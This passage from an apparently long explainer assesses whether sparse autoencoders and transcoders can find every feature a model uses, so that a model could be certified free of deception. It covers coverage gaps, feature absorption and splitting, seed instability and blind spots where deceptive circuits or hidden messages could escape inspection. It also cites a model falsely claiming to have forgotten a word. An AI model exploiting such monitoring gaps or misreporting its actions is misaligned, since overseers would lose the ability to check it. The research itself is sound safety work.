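Steering could also make the model more honest. In one test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this while the word is still in the conversation, but the model said it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its highest observed value, the model gave the word and said it could not really forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Nobody had been looking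 for inner conflict, so this is a small example of how a dictionary can help researchers find something useful that they might not have thought to probe for.

Templeton and colleagues did not claim that any such latent was useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. Like Elhage and colleagues, they expected a model to have features for bad conduct, and a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. Some latents for dangerous AI fire when a user asks the model about itself, but the model may be using them to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. They thought it more informative to ask when these latents activate and which circuits they take part in.

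### The missing boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and can name dozens of streets in many parts of the city. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for each borough, Templeton and colleagues ran each borough's name through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token, and asked Sonnet to describe what each latent fires on. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the borough. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing.

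The test could have missed a few. A latent would not count if it was only the sixth most active, or if its description was too vague. But missing concepts followed a regular pattern, which suggests that most of the gaps are real. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category, and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data. Common names usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries reached further down the list. When they plotted the results against frequency multiplied by the number of working latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided:

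chance that a concept has its own latent ≈ S(log(frequency × working latents))

Here S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half when a concept's frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. So a dictionary with 12 million working latents has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is roughly 85 times as many as their largest dictionary has. If 65% of the latents died again, they would have to train nearly three billion. A dictionary of that size would still be only slightly more likely than not to include the concept. Yet the concept would appear 10,000 times in ten trillion tokens of training data, which is probably enough for a model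 to learn a good deal about it.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, the data must grow in proportion to the dictionary, and a dictionary 85 times larger would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that their data requirement for GPT-4 grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power 0.65, which would reduce the factor to about 1,500. They also point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

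These figures extend a pattern far beyond the sizes tested, and the pattern comes from single-word names. It is hard to say how often a concept like "planning to mislead the user" appears in text. The SAE's training data was also very similar to Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether coverage depends on a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's. If it depends on the SAE's data, researchers could improve coverage of a worrying subject by adding more text about it, but only for subjects they had thought of. The training data for the three Sonnet dictionaries, for example, included no chat transcripts.

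A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The reconstruction could then be accurate even though someone searching the dictionary for New York City would find no latent for it.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. When they reissued the paper in May 2026, its abstract still described the set as incomplete.

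### What GPT-4 loses

Gao and colleagues had a much smaller share of dead latents. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model, and only 7% of the latents died. In their experiments without preventive measures, up to 90% had died. Most of the improvement came from the extra loss term for dead latents and from starting each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. About 15 million latents still worked, more than in a Sonnet dictionary twice the size, so it seems that researchers can largely solve the problem of dead latents through engineering.

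Preserving the model's behaviour was harder, although a popular score makes it look easy. The score compares the model's prediction loss with its real activations, with the SAE's reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero.

score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with the whole residual stream set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks a model, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 can represent a large difference in ability, because a language model's loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training.

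Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The modified model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Running a model entirely on latents would require replacing the activations at many layers, which would probably make its predictions even worse.

The same increase in loss can also mean that more structure is missing from a stronger model. A small part of a strong model may be enough to predict much of ordinary text, which follows from grammar and common knowledge. Suppose a model's most useful skill lowers its average loss by 1 unit, the next by 1/2, the next by 1/3, and so on. Removing the less useful half of its skills then raises the loss by about 0.69 units, however many skills it has. That half is 50 skills in a model with 100 and 5,000 in a model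 with 10,000, and they are the rarest and most specialised. Stating the loss as training compute helps because it compares the altered model with real, weaker models, but the measure is still an average over ordinary text, which rarely includes an opportunity to deceive an overseer.

Bigger dictionaries should reduce the damage, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results for the share of variance that a dictionary with n latents leaves unexplained when k of them are active on each token:

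unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second exponential does not contain n, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. With 128 active latents, the formula gives 23% unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million latents, 20% for a billion, and never less than about 18%. A billion latents is well outside the range they tested, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but adding a constant made the formula fit considerably better. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as those dictionaries grow.

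OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the paper, said that fully mapping a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features" and that many of the latents already found were hard to interpret. A large dictionary can therefore include a feature that no one can recognise.

### Dark matter

Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might reflect non-sparse structure in the activations, or even plain noise. It would matter much less if it were noise that the model ignores. The best evidence on this comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the reconstruction errors of SAEs for three open models (two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). "Dark matter" is their name for whatever an SAE leaves unexplained.

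Researchers separated the SAE's reconstruction error into two parts by trying to predict it from the original activation with a linear function. If the SAE has not yet learned a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. When features don't overlap too much, a linear function of the activation can estimate that strength and so should predict this part of the error. Whatever it cannot predict probably has another cause.

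Engels and colleagues fitted the linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The functions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if the new latents were capturing missing features. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active latents was held fixed. In the other layers they checked, it fell somewhat. They extrapolated the flat trend to still larger dictionaries, but describe this as an assumption.

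The model appears to use the unpredictable part of the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of what they had added. The evidence that the two parts differ in kind is weaker. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the differences were in the expected direction but not large. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in automated tests.

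Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so methods that combine several layers may be able to explain some of it. Engels and colleagues conclude that there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

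"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" found that large dictionaries mostly reconstruct activations poorly on the same tokens as small ones. It also found that a linear function of the activation predicts most of the variation in the size of the error, so someone monitoring a model could flag the tokens on which the dictionary is unreliable. The overlap in errors is a more serious problem for certification, because a second dictionary would probably miss the same parts of the model as the first.

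### Why one good score does not imply another

Variance explained gives the most weight to the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones the model relies on. For example, an activation might have one direction with a variance of 99 that encodes how the text is formatted, and another with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model tells the truth. A dictionary that reconstructs only the formatting direction explains 99% of the variance but omits the direction that determines honesty. If the model didn't use the formatting direction, a dictionary could preserve the model's behaviour perfectly by reconstructing only the honesty direction, even though it would explain just 1% of the variance.

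Real models also rely on small parts of their activations. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among those whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the right answer, Sacramento. Yet they ranked only 97th and 70th by how strongly they fired across the prompt. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a weakly active latent can be an important step in the model's reasoning.

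A dictionary can also explain all the variance without finding any concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with only one active latent per token. Such a dictionary can reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but the researcher learns nothing from it. Something similar can happen with dictionaries of realistic size. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compared SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small language model, with SAEs for an untrained copy with random weights. The two sets of SAEs explained about the same share of the variance, although the untrained copy had not learned any concepts.

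A dictionary can preserve a model's behaviour without having readable units. One made of the model's own neurons would preserve its behaviour exactly, but most neurons are polysemantic. A dictionary could also have a latent for every concept on a checklist and still miss much of what the model represents. People can count the boroughs missing from a dictionary because they already have a list of boroughs, but nobody has a list of the ways a model might represent an intention to deceive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own set of 61 concepts, which depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

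One of their experiments comes closer to what a certificate requires, because it measures how much of a model's behaviour the explanations account for. They used simple word patterns to describe when each latent in a GPT-2 small dictionary fires, then predicted the latents' values from those patterns alone. With the predicted values in place of the real ones, the model did better than one that predicts each word only from the word before it. That is a weak baseline for a language model, but the patterns were deliberately crude and quick to compute, and descriptions in ordinary English might do much better.

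### Dictionaries since 2025

More recent public releases have covered more models and more layers. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time, for most people who want to find latents connected to a model's behaviour. These dictionaries are less than a hundredth the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary. If the relation between frequency and size also held for them, they would have about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 262,000 tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer SAEs for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including some mixture-of-experts models,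 which use only part of their network for each token.

Dictionaries at every layer make it possible to follow a computation through the model, but their quality varies with depth. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the share of variance that a set of residual-stream SAEs left unexplained on the test prompts ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. A circuit traced through layer 22 would therefore depend heavily on uninterpreted material, which attribution graphs collect in error nodes.

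Gathering the data to train a feature dictionary is a big job for the largest models. In *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes its first pass over Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. The company needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, and these activations take up about 33 terabytes even after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year, so the company built a system that handles tens of thousands per second. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about three times in that sample.

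## Whether the features are the model's own units

A dictionary can be complete only if there is a definite list of features for it to match. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return such a list, an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary returns a summary of it. If so, the concepts missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are only a problem of scale. Otherwise, each dictionary is one of many possible lists, and a claim to have checked every feature has no fixed meaning.

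### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. In the smallest dictionary, a single latent fired on base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together fired on about the same text as the single one, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called *feature splitting*.

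Two of the three latents were easy to explain: one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. The digit latent also correctly made the model much less likely to predict another digit, since two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. The third latent was a puzzle until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the base64 code for six spaces. It fired on base64 that decoded to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had expected a one-layer model to make.

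Suppose a reviewer using the smallest dictionary marks the latent labelled "base64" as harmless. The reviewer has also approved "base64 that contains readable text", which might deserve a closer look in a model suspected of passing hidden messages. A reviewer using the next larger dictionary would see that as a separate latent, but would still miss any distinction that appears only with 16,384 latents. Both would have checked every latent in their dictionaries, but a researcher chose the size of those dictionaries.

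Bricken and colleagues found that latents merged as well as split as the dictionaries grew. A general latent can also fail to activate on some of the cases its label appears to cover. Splitting matters more as a result, because what is true of a general latent may not be true of all the more specific latents it splits into.

### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested latents on a question with an undisputed answer: which letter a word begins with. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and the SAEs Google DeepMind had published for it. One of these SAEs has about 16,000 latents, including one that seems to mean "starts with S". That latent fires on many words that start with S, but not on "short".

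The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activation detects the S, but in the dictionary a latent for the word "short" fires in place of the general "starts with S" latent. The word latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the general latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off hurt the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the word latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues use the term *feature absorption* for cases like this, where a word latent supplies the first-letter information in place of the letter latent.

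The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is s for any other S-word and s + t for "short". Both of the following dictionaries rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latent values on other S-words | Latent values on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
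| Separate latents, with directions s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption, with directions s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result in which the second direction may grow longer than 1, which makes the reduction larger. A penalty on the number of active latents favours absorption even more, because one latent fires instead of two. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, it learned the absorbing solution. Absorption can also occur when the features don't form a strict hierarchy. In another run, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

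Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, which included only clear cases where the general latents did not activate at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect.

The general latent for words that start with S misses "short", a clear example, whereas most detectors make their mistakes on borderline cases. Reading the passages on which the general latent fires would not reveal the exception, because the latent is correct on all of them. A latent for deception could likewise pass every test and still not fire on one familiar kind of lie, such as a seller's lie about a used car, because a latent for used-car sales had absorbed it. A reviewer who found the used-car latent would probably label it by its subject and move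 on. Finding every latent that carries deception would require checking the directions of latents with innocent labels for small deception components.

### Missing pieces and compound pieces

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state that the units in a definite list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They tested completeness and atomicity on dictionaries of different sizes, mostly eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 small.

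To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. The reconstruction should improve if the added latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and get worse if it repeats what is already there, because the same content is then added twice. The similarity of the latents' directions mostly predicted which would happen. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next size down. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and when it is active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger dictionary's. So the smaller dictionary is missing some information entirely, rather than representing it with a broader latent.

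The larger dictionaries fail the other test because many of their latents are compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, would use two of them for a blue square, with an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, would use only one, with a penalty of 1.41. This is the same saving as in absorption. An SAE with enough latents can therefore lower its penalty by representing combinations.

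This casts doubt on estimates that a frontier model has billions of features. A dictionary that represents ten independent properties separately, each with ten possible values, needs only 100 latents, but one with a latent for every combination needs ten billion. A researcher who saw new, sensible latents each time the dictionary was enlarged might conclude that the model had many undiscovered features, when the dictionary was only combining the same 100 in new ways.

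To look for compounds in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in an existing SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, Germany, famous people and words beginning with E. The parts resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the meta-SAE's size. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

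However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those for Sonnet. They leave open whether canonical units exist, but their evidence suggests that no single dictionary size supplies them, because small dictionaries omit some features and large ones combine features.

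### The same data from another starting point

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If the latents it learns are the model's own units, another SAE of the same size, trained on the same model and data from a different seed, should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired off the latents of two SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

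Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the small model Pythia 160M, and the two shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. In a typical one of the nine, about 35% of the latents had no match in any of the other eight. At that rate, the nine SAEs together contain about 100,000 latents that appear in only one of them, about three times the number of latents in a single SAE.

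Many of these unshared latents had labels that predicted their activity badly, but others had good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other dictionary has almost nothing in common with it. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, whereas agreement should rise with size if they were approaching a true list. Agreement was higher with longer training and with the older design, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of that design, using smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right, since every run could make the same mistake, and the L1 penalty rewards absorption whatever the seed. Nor does disagreement prove failure,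 because two dictionaries could divide the same content differently, with one separating base64 by letters and digits and the other by what it decodes to.

However, SAEs do seem to recover some features that are not accidents of a single run. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two different one-layer transformers with the same design and training data. They matched each latent with the most similar one from the other model, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They also found latents that resembled features other researchers had reported in quite different models. But Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often were the most likely to appear in all nine dictionaries, while those that fired least often were the most likely to appear in only one, which is a problem for certification because a certificate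 depends heavily on rare features.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

People often take readable latents as a sign that an SAE has found something real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights, which have no learned features. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels on new text with marked tokens.

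In many settings, particularly with larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that much of the result arises because a random network still gives a word the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "trainers" or "papers". Such a latent is real and easy to label, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with it.

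Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained networks, but not in random ones, the latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract features. The latents for code errors and for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages are of this abstract kind, so the result on label scores does not count against them. That result does mean that a high average score cannot show that a dictionary has captured a model's own features.

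Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same problem using data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them at a time to produce artificial activations. Each SAE's settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction was close to it.

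All the designs explained 71% of the variance in this version. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, Matryoshka (a nested design) and BatchTopK (a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens) recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all its directions are wrong.

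TopK's near-perfect result shows that the correct features could be recovered, at least in the easier version. But TopK was the less stable design in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, so success on artificial data does not settle which design to trust on a real model. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were also independent of one another. Dependence between features probably makes recovery harder and certainly makes absorption possible.

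For real models, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions they had prevented from learning properly. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder. A third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust each decoder direction only while its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

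The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and did about as well when the researchers used latents to edit facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. But a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about where the features are, because a similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37°. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and by a rough calculation the best of 73,728 random directions starts with a similarity of about 0.09 to any given target. Turning it 37° towards the target raises that to about 0.67.

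The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse on most tests. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 on the editing test, where ordinary SAEs scored above 0.7. The exception was a test of whether any single latent could detect a concept such as the language of a text. With one setting, an SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE. In a dictionary that large, some latent will match almost any common concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. Ordinary SAEs learn something that random directions lack, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

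### Labels that fit only the strongest firings

Even a stable latent can be mislabeled. A critic of the Sonnet work objected that the Golden Gate Bridge latent mostly fires on something else. By the developers' scoring, a typical passage that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. The label describes the latent's strongest activations, and steering at ten times the highest observed value tests only activations stronger than any observed.

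A latent that is partly a compound would behave this way. Suppose its direction blends the bridge with a general tone of enthusiasm. Strong firings would nearly always involve the bridge, since only the bridge could push the value that high, while enthusiasm about a restaurant would produce many weak ones. A researcher who knew about the blend could explain both, but nobody would discover it from the top 20 passages.

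Weak activations matter less on average, because a latent's effect on the model grows with its value. That is a good reason not to worry about them when using a latent to steer, but it is less reassuring for a certificate, because a weakly active latent can still matter a great deal, as in Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant. A harmful plan could likewise depend on latents at values where their labels no longer apply.

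### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Most of these problems could in principle be faults of SAEs that a better method would fix. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind giving a personal view, argued in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that the list of features itself may not exist. Smith thinks there is good evidence that models represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, with each direction standing for one thing that people can understand by itself. Enumerative safety depends on the strong hypothesis, which the evidence for the weaker claim does little to support.

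Part of the argument is about what counts as a single concept. For example, "dog" seems to be one, but it is unclear whether "greyhound" is too, and whether a model should store it separately or as a variation on "dog". If there is no correct way to divide the world into concepts, the model may not have one either.

Some directions in a model may have meanings unrelated to the input. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might need something similar. Someone looking for text that activates the counter would see no pattern, because the counter makes sense only as part of the program. A latent's role can also change with the circuit. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although the examples that activated them most strongly across all text suggested something more specific.

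The most serious objection for certification is that a system can do something without representing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may select one move over another because of the result of that search. The program must at some point register which move it has selected, but it need not store a readable reason. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but have no representation of that goal. A model could likewise mislead people systematically through many small habits, each harmless by itself, without containing a feature for intending to mislead.

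Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses chess only to show that knowledge can exist in this form. A model that deceives cleverly in unfamiliar situations would probably have to represent a lot, including what its listener believes. Deception by habit should also be easier to catch with ordinary tests, because habits formed in training tend to show up in situations that resemble training. So looking for deception features is not pointless, and Smith thinks it may work perfectly well for finding examples of worrying behaviour. But failing to find one does not show that the model will never deceive.

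### Features of the activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods like SAEs, which study the activations at one place in a model, will tend to find "features of the activations" instead of the features that the model's own computations use. Activations have statistical structure for many reasons, and an SAE will use any structure that shortens its description of them. The random transformers studied by Heap and colleagues are an extreme case, because their activations have plenty of structure even though the models have learned no computation.

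Steering can show that the model uses a latent's direction, but not that the direction is one of the model's units. Suppose a model handles colour and shape separately, and an SAE has a latent for blue squares. Raising that latent raises "blue" and "square" together, so the model writes about blue squares and the label passes the steering test, even though the model has no single unit for blue squares.

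One reader of the post replied that, in cases like this, the dictionary has found the right content and only divided it differently from how the model does. Another pointed out that the post contains no conclusive argument, and someone replied in agreement that this was why the title includes "may be". How much it matters where a dictionary divides the content depends on what people want to use the dictionary for.

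### Which replies help a certificate

Defenders of SAEs can answer that absorption is a fault of the training method, and that Matryoshka SAEs reduce it. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest might contain the first few thousand latents, and each larger one includes all the latents of the one before it, up to the full dictionary.

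The earlier example shows why this should help if the latent for "starts with S" is in the inner dictionary and the latent for "short" is in the outer one. When the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. When the general latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the inner dictionary's error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59 × λ. At λ = 0.1, absorption no longer lowers the total loss, and the best solution has the general latent firing on "short" at about 95% of full strength. If both latents are in the same inner dictionary, that dictionary can absorb as before.

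This reply helps certification, since a certificate needs general latents without hidden exceptions. It does not produce a definite list of features, because the researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the known features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. The features in that test had no hierarchy, so it could not measure absorption, but it shows that fixing absorption would not be enough.

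A second reply is that splitting reflects a real hierarchy in what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues have good evidence for this. A general latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing makes the model predict words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning makes it predict "dataset" and "classifier". The model treats the two contexts differently, so both levels of description are accurate. This helps someone exploring a model, who can start with a coarse dictionary and consult a finer one where something looks interesting. It would help a reviewer certify a model only if whatever they had established about a general latent also held for the narrower latents beneath it. Absorption and merging both violate that condition, and nobody has shown where the splitting stops.

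The most general reply is that units can be useful without being unique. Engineers can describe the same bridge in different coordinates and reach the same conclusion about whether it will stand. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practically useful way of dividing up a model's activations. Such usefulness is enough for steering a model or finding a fault. A latent that exposes a problem is just as useful if nine other dictionaries lack it. For this purpose, disagreement between seeds is even an advantage, because each new dictionary is another chance to find something.

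In principle, a certificate could also do without unique units. If a dictionary rebuilt the activations exactly, and its labels were true at every value of every latent, a proof about those latents would be a proof about the model. Any such dictionary would do, just as engineers can choose their coordinates freely because every choice keeps all the information. But existing dictionaries lose some of the information, and different ones lose different parts. A circuit for deceiving a customer might appear as three clearly labelled latents in one dictionary, and be spread thinly over forty latents about retail, politeness and product faults in another. A search of the second dictionary could then miss the circuit.

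## How attribution graphs are built and what they showed

Finding a harmful circuit also requires knowing how latents connect, which an SAE's dictionary does not show. An SAE can show that a latent for Polish surnames is active before an MLP and that another latent is active after it, but not whether the first affected the second. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a latent's direction usually involves many of them.

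Researchers can test the connection on one prompt by switching off the Polish surname latent and measuring the change in the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues note that the result applies only to that prompt. On other text, English surnames might activate the later latent just as well, or the Polish surname latent might be active without affecting it. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

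### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. With TC(x) for the prediction and zᵢ for the value of latent i, training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … )

Latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. A transcoder at a later layer reads from the same stream. At any one token, the direct influence of latent i on a later latent j is therefore

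influence of i on j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With an SAE, the second factor would have to be computed through the MLP's neurons and would change with the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues found little loss of quality from using transcoders instead of SAEs. In a blind test of 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from the same layer of a small model, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders.

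They also tried to work out what latents in GPT-2 small responded to from their connections, without looking at any text that activated them. One latent received input from latents that, judging by their weights, responded to semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the passages that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

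### The cross-layer transcoder

A model often strengthens the same information in one layer after another. If every layer has its own transcoder, this appears as a chain of nearly identical latents. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with per-layer transcoders, they found a seven-step path consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen. This repetition may happen because the residual stream's vectors grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information so that new information doesn't outweigh it.

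Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the benefit as a less redundant graph, because one latent can stand for a signal that would otherwise appear as several disconnected nodes. For latents at layer k and the MLP output at layer L, the equations are:

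aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷ_L = D(1→L) a₁ + D(2→L) a₂ + … + D(L→L) a_L

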